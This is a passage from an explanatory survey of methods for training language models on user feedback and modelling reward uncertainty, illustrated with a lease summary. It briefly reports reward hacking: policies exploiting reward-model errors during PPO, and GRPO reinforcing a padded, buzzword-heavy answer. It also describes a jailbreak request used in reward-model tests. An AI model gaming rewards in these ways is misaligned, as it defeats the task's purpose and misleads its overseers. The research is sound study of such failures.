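The vague complaint makes both weights negative but gives no information about which feature is worse, so the variance of the difference between the weights stays at 50. The second message attributes most of the first complaint to the length, which makes the wrong notice period look less serious than before. That would be a reasonable inference about a matter of taste, but a wrong notice period is a serious fault whether or not it annoyed the user.

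When people taught this learner in live games, it earned an average of 34.7% of the highest possible score over ten rounds. A "pragmatic" version earned 42.8%, close to the 44.3% that human learners earned with slightly more information. The pragmatic version also assumed that naming something without comment is praise, and that features the teacher leaves out are not worth having. The second assumption suits a game with a few colours and shapes. Applied to the lease, it would make the user's silence about deposits a reason to drop them from the summary.

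People also choose words to suit the situation in front of them. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, had pairs of people play a flight-booking game. One player received a set of preferences, looked at three flights, and told the other which one to book. "The JetBlue flight" might reveal a liking for JetBlue, or it might just be the easiest way to point at the right flight. Their model of the speaker mixes the two possibilities:

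$$P(u \mid w, M) = \alpha\,P_{\text{action}}(u \mid w, M) + (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{reward}}(u \mid w)$$

M is the set of flights on offer. The first term is the chance that a user would choose these words to point to the best flight in M, and the second is the chance that they would choose them to describe their preferences in general. With α = 0.5, the model's estimate of the preferences picked the right flight from new sets of three 59.1% of the time. Treating every message as only pointing to a flight gave 52.8%, and treating every message as only describing general preferences gave 57.8%. Always using whichever of the two did better in that round would have given 62.9%, but the model lacks the information needed to make that choice. Lin and colleagues note that someone who likes "the cheap jetblue flight" may or may not like JetBlue. "Too long" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could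 apply to this page or to every summary the user will request.

Both methods need a predefined list of features, nine in the shapes game and eight for flights. Nobody can write such a list for everything a user might say about a document.

### How SLIFT sorts a message

A language model can describe a requested change in words, so no list is needed. Li and colleagues use this in SLIFT, a training method published in August 2026. SLIFT sorts each part of a message into one of three classes, according to how widely the trainer should apply that part, and does not use probabilities.

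A frozen copy of the model reads the request, the old answer and the user's next message, and lists the points the user made. It then labels each point separately, with only the original request as context. Let V(x) be the set of fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) the subset that also satisfies point c.

- **Fix**, a requirement of the task: V(x; c) = V(x). Every valid answer has the property, so an answer without it is wrong or incomplete.
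- **Spec**, an optional refinement: V(x; c) is smaller than V(x) but not empty. Some valid answers have the property and others don't.
- **Null**, nothing to learn from: the point doesn't name a specific property that an answer to x could have. Separate requests, bare reactions and demands that contradict the request belong here, along with anything the model can't label reliably.

The labelling prompt warns that a user's asking for something later is no evidence that the original request required it.

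SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights attached to the frozen model. The first, called the Generalist, learns the requirements by self-distillation, meaning that the model learns to imitate its own behaviour when it has better information. At each position t in the old answer, the method computes three sets of probabilities for the next token. The Generalist produces p<sup>G</sup> from the request alone. The frozen model produces p<sup>H</sup> from the request together with the list of requirements, and p<sup>B</sup> from the request alone. Training minimises the average, over answers of length T, of

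$$L_G = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^G_t \,\|\, p^H_t\big) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^G_t \,\|\, p^B_t\big)\Big]$$

The first term pulls the Generalist towards what the model would write if someone had told it the requirements, and the second keeps it near its original behaviour. Li and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which makes the best compromise at each position a weighted geometric mean with two-thirds of the weight on the informed model. Suppose the only possible next words are "one" and "two", and the frozen model gives "one" a probability of 60% before reading the correction and 5% after. The loss is then lowest when the Generalist gives "one" a probability of about 14%.

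This procedure never writes a new answer. A rewrite usually changes things that nobody complained about, and fine-tuning on it would teach the model those changes too.

The second adapter, the Specialist, learns when an optional refinement is worth making. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then outputs either KEEP, or APPLY followed by a short instruction. The frozen model builds the Specialist's training examples from refinements users asked for, keeping only those that something in the request or answer makes relevant. In one test case, the request was for an email asking a manager for feedback on a dashboard. The Generalist's email covered everything, and the Specialist's instruction was to shorten the opening and put two of the questions in bullets so that a busy manager could scan them. The Generalist then revised the email once.

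### Sorting the lease reply

The notice period is a Fix and the cover email is Null, so SLIFT trains the model to get the period right but not to attach emails to summaries.

The length complaint could be either a Fix or a Spec. As a Fix, it teaches the Generalist to write shorter summaries for everyone, including the housing adviser who wants every clause. As a Spec, it may teach the Specialist to suggest cuts when a summary runs to a page. SLIFT's rule assumes that the request already determines the set of valid answers, V(x). When the request is ambiguous, the trainer doesn't know what belongs in that set, so the rule replaces uncertainty about the complaint with uncertainty about V(x), which a single label doesn't show. The labelling model could choose Null in such cases, but only if it detects the ambiguity.

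The Specialist can't fully correct a wrong guess either, because it has no information about who the user is. It treats two people who send the same request the same way, even if their tastes differ.

For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, 19% of the points in real user feedback were classified as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. Requirements (Fix) made up about three in ten of the points that weren't Null. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' model classified nearly half of complaints and corrections as ones that should apply to everyone. The two studies count different things, but the gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how the trainer words the test.

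Li and colleagues had a larger model relabel 1,500 points from real feedback, and its labels matched 83–85% of the original labels in each class. No people took part in this check, so it would miss labels that both models got wrong because of the same mistaken assumption about what a summary must be like.

### What the sorting adds

The main tests use simulated feedback from MemoryBench, where a language model plays the user, and real feedback from WildFB, which contains follow-up messages that Peng and colleagues took from WildChat. Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 of these messages. In the table, the MemoryBench column shows the Qwen3 model's average score on new tasks after training on simulated feedback, and the other two columns show its scores after training on real feedback.

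| Training | MemoryBench | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 82.6 | 44.5 |
| Fine-tuning on answers rewritten with the feedback | 48.6 | 81.8 | 43.4 |
| Self-distillation from the whole message | 49.6 | 79.8 | 41.8 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 86.4 | 47.7 |
| SLIFT, one label for the whole message | 53.0 | 83.8 | 45.5 |
| SLIFT, labels chosen without seeing the request | 51.1 | 83.0 | 44.3 |
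| SLIFT, Fix and Spec in one adapter | 52.3 | 82.9 | 44.6 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 84.4 | 47.0 |
| SLIFT, Specialist trained only on APPLY | 51.2 | 72.2 | 46.4 |

SLIFT also raised all three scores for a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model, by 2.5 to 3.8 points. Scores on MMLU-Pro, the knowledge test, hardly changed for either model.

Labelling points without the request removes most of the benefit, which supports the idea that the same words can be a requirement in one task and a preference in another. Without KEEP examples, which show when to leave an answer alone, the Specialist spoiled so many good answers that the IFEval score fell ten points below the untrained model's.

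The claim that preferences do harm when they become default behaviour has less support. The fair comparison is between a single adapter trained on both kinds of point and a Generalist that never learns the preferences. After training on real feedback, adding the preferences lowered the Qwen3 model's scores by 1.5 points on IFEval and 2.4 on AlpacaEval, but raised the Ministral model's scores by 0.3 points on both. None of the benchmarks directly measures how often a model imposes one user's preference on someone who doesn't share it.

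The Specialist raised the IFEval score by about two points for both models. This is odd because IFEval only checks whether an answer obeys the instructions in the request, and by definition an optional refinement makes no difference to that. The Specialist probably works partly by checking the answer again and catching missed requirements. Giving the untrained model one round of self-criticism would show how much of the gain comes from this extra check, but Li and colleagues did not run this comparison.

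The simulated feedback is also much easier to learn from. A language model judged that 97% of first follow-ups in MemoryBench were relevant, specific and possible to act on, compared with 50% in WildFB. The two right-hand columns of the table are more relevant to a trainer who plans to use real logs.

### Learning from the whole message

Kleine Buening and colleagues use self-distillation from the whole message and relate it to the Bayesian approach. Their method computes a log-ratio for each token. They prove that, under idealised assumptions, the sum of these log-ratios over a complete answer equals the user's hidden reward for that answer minus a normalising term.

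A model that simply predicted which answer came before the complaint "it's two months, not one" would make the words "one month" more likely, because the answer probably contained them. The method avoids this by prompting the model to use the later message as a guide to answering the request. It therefore relies on the model's ability to interpret complaints, and gains were smaller or less consistent for some of the weaker models tested.

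The method also has no rule for deciding how widely a request applies. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email and then asks for it to be rewritten in a formal tone. Training lowers the probability of words such as "Hey" and "Quick", and the researchers expect the model to write more formal work emails in future. Under SLIFT's rule, the formal tone would be a Spec, because an informal email can be valid.

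Learning everything makes more sense when the model serves only one person. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who liked short, casual, beginner-friendly summaries. After 50 exchanges, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's more than 85% of the time. When they reversed a simulated user's tastes after 250 exchanges, the model soon changed its style to match. Both the simulated user and the judge were language models, and the user's tastes were the same for every task, whereas a real person may want short emails but long legal summaries.

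The two research groups report conflicting results for real conversations. In the original study, training on whole messages raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's IFEval score by 1.1 points, but in Li and colleagues' rerun it lowered the score by 2.7. The rerun used a different selection of conversations and trained an adapter. It also lacked SLIFT's term for keeping the model near its original behaviour and used a tenth of SLIFT's learning rate. Because the two methods differ in more than sorting, the ablations within SLIFT are better evidence for sorting than the comparison between the methods.

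### Rules and stored intents

A trainer can also turn messages into explicit rules, as the UNO system does in *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026). If a user complains that a news report about a scientific paper is too technical, UNO extracts rules such as "use an accessible style" and "emphasise real-world impact". It rewrites the answer to follow these rules and groups similar requests and rules into clusters.

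UNO then has the model predict the rules for each request without seeing the feedback, and measures how far the predictions are from the real rules. Where the gap is small, it trains an adapter to prefer the rewritten answers. Where the gap is large, the rules might be valuable and new to the model, or they might be nonsense, and the model can't distinguish the two. For those clusters, UNO trains a critic that suggests changes to a draft, without changing the model that writes the answers. This is cautious, but it means UNO trains most directly on feedback that the model could nearly have predicted.

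UNO raised the Qwen3 model's scores on the four groups of MemoryBench tasks by 0.8 to 3.9 points. On two of those groups, Wang and colleagues also tried only looking up rules from similar requests and adding them to the prompt, which left the model 2 to 6 points below its untrained scores. A rule such as "keep it to half a page" doesn't include the circumstances that made it sensible, and a similar-looking request may come from someone in a different position.

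LiveAsset, Liu and colleagues' system for agents, keeps those circumstances. It stores each inferred intent outside the model's weights as an explanation of what the user wanted and why, a list of requirements that a program can check, and any relevant facts. It infers the intent from the correction and the results before and after it. The later result is useful because many users point out a problem without saying what they want instead.

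In an example from LiveAsset, an agent helping a user review a hair styler writes in its draft that the styler saves ten minutes. The user objects because they never timed it. LiveAsset stores the requirement to leave a placeholder when the time is unknown, along with the reason, which is that personal claims should reflect real experience. When the agent later writes another product review, a checker compares the draft with the stored intents that seem relevant and returns it to the agent if it violates any that apply.

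On π-Bench, a set of research and reporting tasks, agents redid tasks on which simulated users had already corrected them. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as the agent, LiveAsset met 92.5% of the requirements revealed in those corrections. An agent that received the complete earlier conversations met 80.1%, and one using TellOnce, a program that compiles corrections into rules, 73.8%. Across three benchmarks and two models, removing the explanations while keeping the requirements and facts lowered LiveAsset's results by 3 to 14 points.

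The advantage is less certain on new tasks. On PAST-Bench, which tests whether agents can reuse experience in related work, LiveAsset scored 0.956 with GPT-6 Luna, compared with 0.933 for the complete conversations. With DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, it scored 0.866, well below the 0.957 for the complete conversations. The simulated users also knew the benchmarks' scoring criteria, so their corrections were more reliable than those of real users would be.

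For the lease user, a stored intent might be that summaries for this tenant should fit on half a page because the tenant will read them on a phone. If the reason turns out to be wrong, someone can find and correct the entry, which is much easier than finding and removing a mistaken lesson in the model's weights.

### When the correction is wrong

A user may misread the lease and "correct" a notice period that was right. SLIFT has some protection against this when the request includes the lease, because the labelling model can detect that the user's claim contradicts the lease and choose Null. If the user had described the lease from memory, the model would have nothing to compare the claim with.

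In *Knowing When to Yield*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) let an agent check a correction before acting on it. The agent does household tasks in a text-based simulation, where a simulated speaker tells it where to find an object and is wrong half the time. Let π be the probability that the speaker is right. The agent picks whichever of four responses has the lowest expected loss. In one case, the speaker says that a saltshaker is in cabinet 2, and the agent treats this as equally likely to be true or false, so π = 0.5.

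| Response | Expected loss | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | (1 − π) × cost of accepting a false claim | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Reject | π × cost of rejecting a true claim | 0.5 × 1 = 0.50 |
| Ask the speaker | Cost of asking, if the speaker always answers correctly | 0.25 |
| Look | Cost of looking, if looking always settles the matter | 0.10 |

The agent opens the cabinet, finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the correction. The cost of looking is 0.15 lower than the cost of asking, the next best response, and this difference is the value of information from looking.

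The same rule suits the notice period, because rereading one clause takes little effort. With these penalties, an agent should accept the user's correction without rereading the clause only if it is more than 90% sure the user is right. A tenant who relies on the wrong period could lose a month's rent, so the penalty for accepting a false correction might reasonably be ten times as large. The agent should then reread the clause unless it is more than 99% sure.

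Cheng and colleagues tested the rule in 308 scenarios, giving the agent estimates of where objects usually are. The agent using the rule made four mistakes about the corrections, while an agent that relied on the estimates alone made 32. It remains unclear whether looking is better than asking. An agent that could ask but not look had slightly higher total costs, by 0.21 units, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.63 in favour of looking to 0.22 in favour of asking only. Every agent finished every task, so the mistakes were recoverable. The study covered only one kind of claim, expressed in stock sentences, and no people took part.

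Cheng and colleagues used the checks to guide an agent's actions and didn't train a model on the results. A trainer could run the same checks on logged corrections and discard any that the evidence contradicts. This would work for the notice period but not for "too long", because rereading the lease can't show how much detail the user wanted.

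## Modelling uncertainty about the reward

When no check can settle what a user meant, the trainer can make the reward model represent that uncertainty. Suppose a reward model scores two summaries of the lease. Summary A gives the main duties in half a page, and its score has mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.2. Summary B covers every clause, and its score has mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1.0. Ordinary RLHF uses a single score for each answer, so it would favour B. Whether it should depends on why B's score is so uncertain.

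### Missing data and disagreement

The reward model may have been trained on few summaries like B, in which case more labels would narrow the estimate. This is called epistemic uncertainty. Users may also disagree about whether they like a complete summary, and more labels wouldn't narrow that spread. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty, though the term implies randomness and fits badly when every user has a firm opinion. Much of this spread would disappear if the reward model took the user's identity as an input.

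*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods from ETH Zurich, gives a standard way to separate the two. Let Y be 1 if a person picks B and 0 if they pick A, and let θ be the reward model's parameters, which limited data leave uncertain. Then

$$\text{Var}[Y] = \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\text{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

More data would remove the first term. Suppose ten separately trained reward models all give B a 50% chance of winning. The total variance is 0.25, and all of it comes from disagreement or indifference among people. If five of the models give B a 90% chance and the other five give it 10%, the total is still 0.25, but 0.16 of it comes from differences between the models' predictions. More labels would show which five models were more accurate.

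| Method | What its spread measures | With unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|
| Several reward models trained separately (an ensemble) | How much the score depends on limited data | Shrinks towards zero |
| One reward model that outputs a distribution of scores | Disagreement, careless labels and other hidden context | Stays |

The models in a Bradley–Terry ensemble can therefore all give the same score to an answer that people disagree about. A model that outputs a distribution can be just as misleading on an unfamiliar prompt, because it doesn't measure the uncertainty in its estimate of the spread. If no labeler saw the lease, both methods can give a confident score to a summary with the wrong notice period.

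### A distribution in place of one score

Siththaranjan and colleagues, who showed that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by Borda count, call their remedy distributional preference learning. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer and treats its value as normally distributed. The chance that a beats b is then

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

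where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the choices people made. In the lease example, B beats A with probability Φ(0.2/1.02), or about 58%.

The other version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and gives each answer a probability for every one of them:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sum_{i>j} p_i(a)\,p_j(b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i(a)\,p_i(b)$$

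These score bins can represent two camps, which a normal distribution can't.

To measure how much hidden context matters across a dataset, the researchers borrow r² from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\text{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2(a)]}$$

Here r² is the share of the variation in value that the answers account for. On Anthropic's data, the mean-and-variance version gave an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the mixture. The version with bins gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the two criteria therefore lowered r² in both versions, but no particular value indicates a problem by itself, since 0.53 was the result for the mixture in the first version and for harmlessness alone in the second. Careless labelling would also lower r².

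Siththaranjan and colleagues also used the distribution to rank answers more cautiously. They ranked each answer by the first percentile of its distribution, a score that the answer has a 99% chance of exceeding, and repeated their test with answers to jailbreaks. All the reward models in the table were trained on the mixed labels.

| Reward model and ranking | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
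|---|---|---|
| One score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, by first percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Score bins, by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Score bins, by first percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution didn't help by itself. When answers were ranked by mean score, both versions preferred harmful answers more often than the ordinary reward model did. Only the cautious ranking, which used the first percentile, lowered the rate. It worked because the hidden conflict was between helpfulness and harmlessness. In one example, a user attempts a jailbreak by requesting an encyclopedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The article has a higher mean score than the refusal, but its spread is so wide that its first percentile is lower. If the conflict had been about length, the same ranking would have favoured whichever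 length no one strongly disliked.

A milder form of caution subtracts half the standard deviation from the mean. Summary A then scores 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9 and summary B scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so A ranks higher. A overtakes B once the penalty exceeds a quarter of the standard deviation. Scoring by the first percentile, which lies 2.33 standard deviations below the mean in a normal distribution, would therefore favour A by a wide margin.

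### What comparisons can't show about the spread

The mean-and-variance formula contains only the sum of the two variances, so a single pair can't show which answer is more divisive. If we swap the standard deviations in the lease example, B still wins 58% of comparisons. But with the same penalty, A now scores 0.5 and B scores 1.1, so the cautious choice is B.

Comparing both summaries with many other answers can separate the two standard deviations, but it can't determine the overall scale of the scores. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. This rescaling doesn't affect r² or a ranking by mean minus half the standard deviation, but it can change a ranking that penalises variance. If the penalty is a tenth of the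 variance, B leads A by 1.1 to about 1.0. If we first multiply all the scores by ten, A leads B by 9.6 to 2.0.

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two anchors, which are quality thresholds τ<sub>1</sub> < τ<sub>2</sub>. If q<sub>k</sub> is the chance that an answer's value exceeds τ<sub>k</sub>, and z<sub>k</sub> = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(q<sub>k</sub>), then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

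Suppose "acceptable" means a value above 0 and "good" a value above 1. If about 88% of people call summary B acceptable and 58% call it good, z<sub>1</sub> is about 1.2 and z<sub>2</sub> about 0.2, which gives σ = 1.0 and μ = 1.2. For summary A, nearly everyone would say "acceptable" and half would say "good". Those answers give the mean but show only that the standard deviation is small, because thresholds work best where people's verdicts differ.

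In the experiments, however, the anchor labels came from models rather than people. An existing reward model or a DeepSeek language model scored each answer, and the researchers set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of those scores. The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the comparisons reflect the same underlying values. One automatic label per answer doesn't show what share of people would call the answer good, so the fitted variance may partly describe how unpredictable the scoring model is.

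Anchoring did not improve accuracy on every test. After training on MultiPref, with one of the DeepSeek models supplying the anchors, a 3-billion-parameter reward model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the shares of annotators choosing each answer scored 71.7%. On PPE-P, which tests agreement with real human preferences, the anchored model scored 58.2% and the Bradley–Terry model 59.3%. With two of the other training sets, anchoring raised PPE-P accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 points. None of the baselines received the judges' scores, so some of the RewardBench gain may come from copying a stronger model. Giving the same scores to a Bradley–Terry model would show how much of the gain comes from copying.

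Score bins have a related problem. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to spread its probability over a fixed set of ratings, and can use labels of good, normal and bad to anchor them. But its formula gives no credit for ties. If people are indifferent between two answers, the natural description is to put both at the same rating, which the formula gives a likelihood of zero. Putting one answer in the middle and splitting the other between the top and the bottom fits the data much better, but looks like strong disagreement. The version by Siththaranjan and colleagues counts a tie as half a win, so it doesn't force this split. A wide spread can therefore come from how the training treats ties, which is worth checking before reading the spread as disagreement.

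### Opinions with more than one peak

Summary B's mean of 1.2 and standard deviation of 1.0 could describe either a smooth range of opinion or two camps, one valuing the summary at 2.2 and the other at 0.2. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a model that can tell these cases apart. Like many image generators, it starts with random noise. A small network removes the noise step by step until a score is left. Repeating this 32 times for the same answer gives 32 scores, which can fall into several clusters.

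Repeated human ratings support the idea. In HelpSteer2, 24% of answers received both low and high ratings for helpfulness. The diffusion model's scores formed separate clusters more often when annotators disagreed more. This happened for 37.6% of answers whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings.

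Annotators disagreed more often when the diffusion model produced separate clusters, but the clusters are only a weak sign of disagreement. Annotators differed by at least two points on about 53% of the answers with separate clusters, compared with 43% of all answers. The predicted distributions were closer to people's ratings of helpfulness than a single distribution used for every answer, with an average distance of 0.80 points compared with 1.03. For correctness, the diffusion model did better on the same measure but worse on two others.

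These results come from a model trained on ratings. When only comparisons are available, Wang and colleagues assign made-up ratings of 0.5 to the chosen answer and −0.5 to the rejected one. If a kind of answer wins half its comparisons, the model is then trained towards both ratings, whether people are divided over that kind of answer or indifferent to it. A trainer who wants to detect groups with opposing preferences should collect several ratings per answer.

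### Ensembles and other estimates of missing data

RewardUQ compares four ways to estimate how much a score depends on limited data:

- Twenty small networks, each reading the same language model's internal representation of the answer
- Eight copies of the language model, each with its own adapter
- One DPO-trained model run 20 times with random parts switched off, known as dropout
- One linear scoring layer with a formula for the uncertainty of its weights, known as a Bayesian linear head

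Each method outputs a score and an interval around it. If the interval extends two standard deviations either side of the score, summary A's would run from 0.6 to 1.4 and summary B's from −0.8 to 3.2. With those intervals, the chance that B beats A could be between 10% and 93%. The comparison counts a prediction as confident only if the two intervals don't overlap, and favours methods whose predictions are confident when right and unsure when wrong.

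Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so one ensemble member might score two answers 5 and 4 while another scores them −5 and −6. Both members predict the same preference between the answers, but the gap between their scores looks like high uncertainty. To prevent this, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that keeps each member's scores centred near zero.

The Bayesian head did best in most settings but fell behind the small networks on one of the three training sets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged did much better when that model had already been trained to score answers. Larger models brought diminishing gains, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. A team with a limited budget should probably find a good reward model to start from before choosing a way to estimate uncertainty.

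### Using the estimate

The most common use is to lower the score of uncertain answers during reinforcement learning. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several such rules from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

The expectation is over the possible rewards r. The formula approaches the mean when β is very large and the lowest score in the ensemble when β is close to zero. For normally distributed rewards, it equals exactly μ − σ²/(2β), so A scores higher than B whenever β is below 2.4. The researchers suggest using the same β as in the RLHF penalty for moving away from the SFT model, though they note that the two could differ.

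The normal approximation can be very inaccurate when the reward models in an ensemble split into two groups. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and two score it at −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance 2.56. With β = 0.1, the exact formula gives about −1.8, but the approximation gives −11.6, far below the lowest score from any model. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the approximation for small ensembles, because a few models provide little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. They also derive a version with the opposite sign, in which uncertainty raises the reward. The case for a penalty therefore depends on the risk that the policy will learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, not on uncertainty alone.

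Some algorithms make that danger worse. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of four answers to a request for a brief tip. A padded answer full of bold text and buzzwords scores 20, while a good, concise one scores 8. The average is 9, so training reinforces the padded answer (+1.66) and slightly discourages the good one (−0.15). The paper's method estimates an interval for each reward and gives less weight to answers with wide intervals.

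The model can also abstain when it is uncertain, and the evidence for this is stronger. Wang and colleagues ranked decisions by uncertainty, measured as how often the two answers' sampled scores fell in the opposite order to their means. Dropping the least certain 30% raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1% on helpfulness pairs and from 74.0% to 78.5% on harmlessness pairs. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean improved accuracy by less than 0.4 points. Any reward model would be more accurate if it could skip its closest calls, so the gain from abstaining may not come entirely from modelling a distribution. Still, the uncertainty estimate seems more useful for identifying doubtful decisions than for making them. If training skipped every contested prompt, the policy would get no direct guidance on those requests.

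The trainer can also send doubtful items to a person. This works best when the models in an ensemble disagree, because a new label supplies missing data. When people disagree, another label only adds one more opinion, and it would be better to find out why they disagree. *Leveraging Human Input to Enable Robust, Interactive, and Aligned AI Systems* (Brown, 2025) describes a similar approach for robots, which hedge across several possible rewards and request human input where they are likely to go wrong.

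When users fall into two stable camps, the natural response is to personalise. Suppose half of users value summary B at 2.2 and half at 0.2, while everyone values summary A at about 1.0. Always giving B yields an average of 1.2, always giving A, the cautious choice, yields 1.0, and giving each user the summary they prefer yields 1.6. Personalising requires some information about the user, such as whether they are a tenant or a housing adviser, and one way to get it is to ask.

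### Whether the estimates hold on new kinds of prompt

A reward model is calibrated if the answers it gives a 70% chance of winning win about 70% of the time. The RewardUQ models were trained on one collection of comparisons and tested on another, RewardBench, and their predicted probabilities were typically off by less than ten percentage points on average. Their intervals also scored well, but that measure only penalises intervals that miss the true rate, so an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. RewardBench also designates one answer in each pair as better, so it can't show whether a model can predict when people would disagree.

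Pan and colleagues use held-out data to set the width of their intervals, which guarantees that at least a chosen share, say 90%, contain the true reward. The guarantee assumes that new answers resemble the held-out ones, but reinforcement learning breaks this assumption by changing the answers the policy writes. The guarantee for individual answers, as opposed to the average, also requires ratings with a single peak, so it doesn't cover an answer that divides people into two camps.

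According to Hahami and colleagues, a variance estimated from an ensemble of only five members has a typical error of about 71%. They also say that the Bradley–Terry loss damages calibration when it treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same win. This is another reason to keep every annotator's label.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) proposes discounting rewards when the models in an ensemble disagree and when annotators disagree. It reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, in which behaviour scores highly but defeats the purpose of the task. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots with artificial annotators. The method assumes that reward errors are larger where uncertainty is higher, which fails when all the annotators share a blind spot.

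A trainer could test a reward model's uncertainty estimates before relying on them by leaving one kind of prompt, such as those about legal documents, out of training. Several people would then compare each pair of answers to those prompts. If the model is calibrated, the share of people it predicts will prefer each answer should match the share who do, and the spread of its reward estimates should be widest for the answers on which people disagree.

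### Whether caution protects minorities

In the Pell Grant example, the answer that explains the grant has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 4.0, because only the low-income 20% of users value it. The answer that leaves the grant out has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Subtracting half the standard deviation from the mean gives 0 for the explanation and 0.6 for the omission. This cautious scoring therefore favors leaving out information that low-income students need, even if the reward model predicts exactly how much they need it.

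Caution has the opposite effect when an answer would harm the minority. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to 95% of users and −10 to the other 5%, while a plainer answer is worth 1 to everyone. The first answer has the higher mean, 1.4, but its standard deviation is 2.6, so the same penalty cuts its score to about 0.1, below the plainer answer's score of 1.

A variance penalty treats a large benefit to a few people the same as a large harm to them. A low percentile at least responds only to bad outcomes. The first percentile is −10 for the riskier answer and 0 for both Pell Grant answers, which tie because the percentile ignores how much anyone gains. Comparisons alone don't reveal these values, so a trainer has to find out from other sources whether the minority stands to gain or lose. If the system can tell which students have low incomes, it can explain the grant only to them.

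### From the reward model to the trained model

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only reward models, as did RewardUQ, but a reward model that scores better doesn't always lead to a better policy. Fang and colleagues ran two tests of policies, using reward models trained on MultiPref. In the first, best-of-N selection, a 1-billion-parameter policy wrote several answers and the reward model picked one. In the second, they trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. A larger reward model scored the results in place of people.

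| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P | During PPO training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, shares of annotators | 71.7% | 59.3% | No rapid decline |
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | Quality soon fell |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | Quality soon fell |

All three models performed about equally well in best-of-N selection, but only the two with higher RewardBench accuracy failed in PPO, where training ran long enough for the policy to learn to exploit their errors. Accuracy on real human preferences would have been a better guide in this case, though three models are too few to establish a rule. The anchored models stayed stable throughout PPO training. Ranking answers by a lower percentile of their score also improved best-of-N results, which is some of the most direct evidence that the spread itself is useful.

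Wang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy separately with each of three reward models. The policy's MT-Bench score rose from 59.4 to 74.8 with the diffusion model, and to 73.6 and 71.5 with two models that output single scores. On Arena-Hard, a harder test, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0. The order matches the reward models' average accuracy, but the differences are small. The diffusion model's reward was probably the mean of its samples, as the researchers recommend for ordinary RLHF. If so, the policy gained from better scores and training did not use the uncertainty. Training a second policy with the same diffusion model and a penalty for spread among its samples would show whether the uncertainty adds anything.

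## Deciding whether to ask, act or offer several readings

A model that doesn't know which summary a user wants can ask, write the more likely one, or write both. The choice depends on how uncertain the model is, how much trouble a question causes, and what happens after a mistake.

### A reward that only the user knows

Researchers describe this situation as an assistance game, in which a user and an assistant share one reward but only the user knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to conversations with language models.

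The user has an intent θ and opens with a request. The assistant can then ask a question or act, and the user can answer, correct the result or end the conversation. Both players receive the same reward:

$$R = G(s,\theta) - C(a)$$

G measures how well the final state s serves the intent. C measures the trouble that a message or action a causes the user, such as having to read a question, type a reply or deal with a wrong result.

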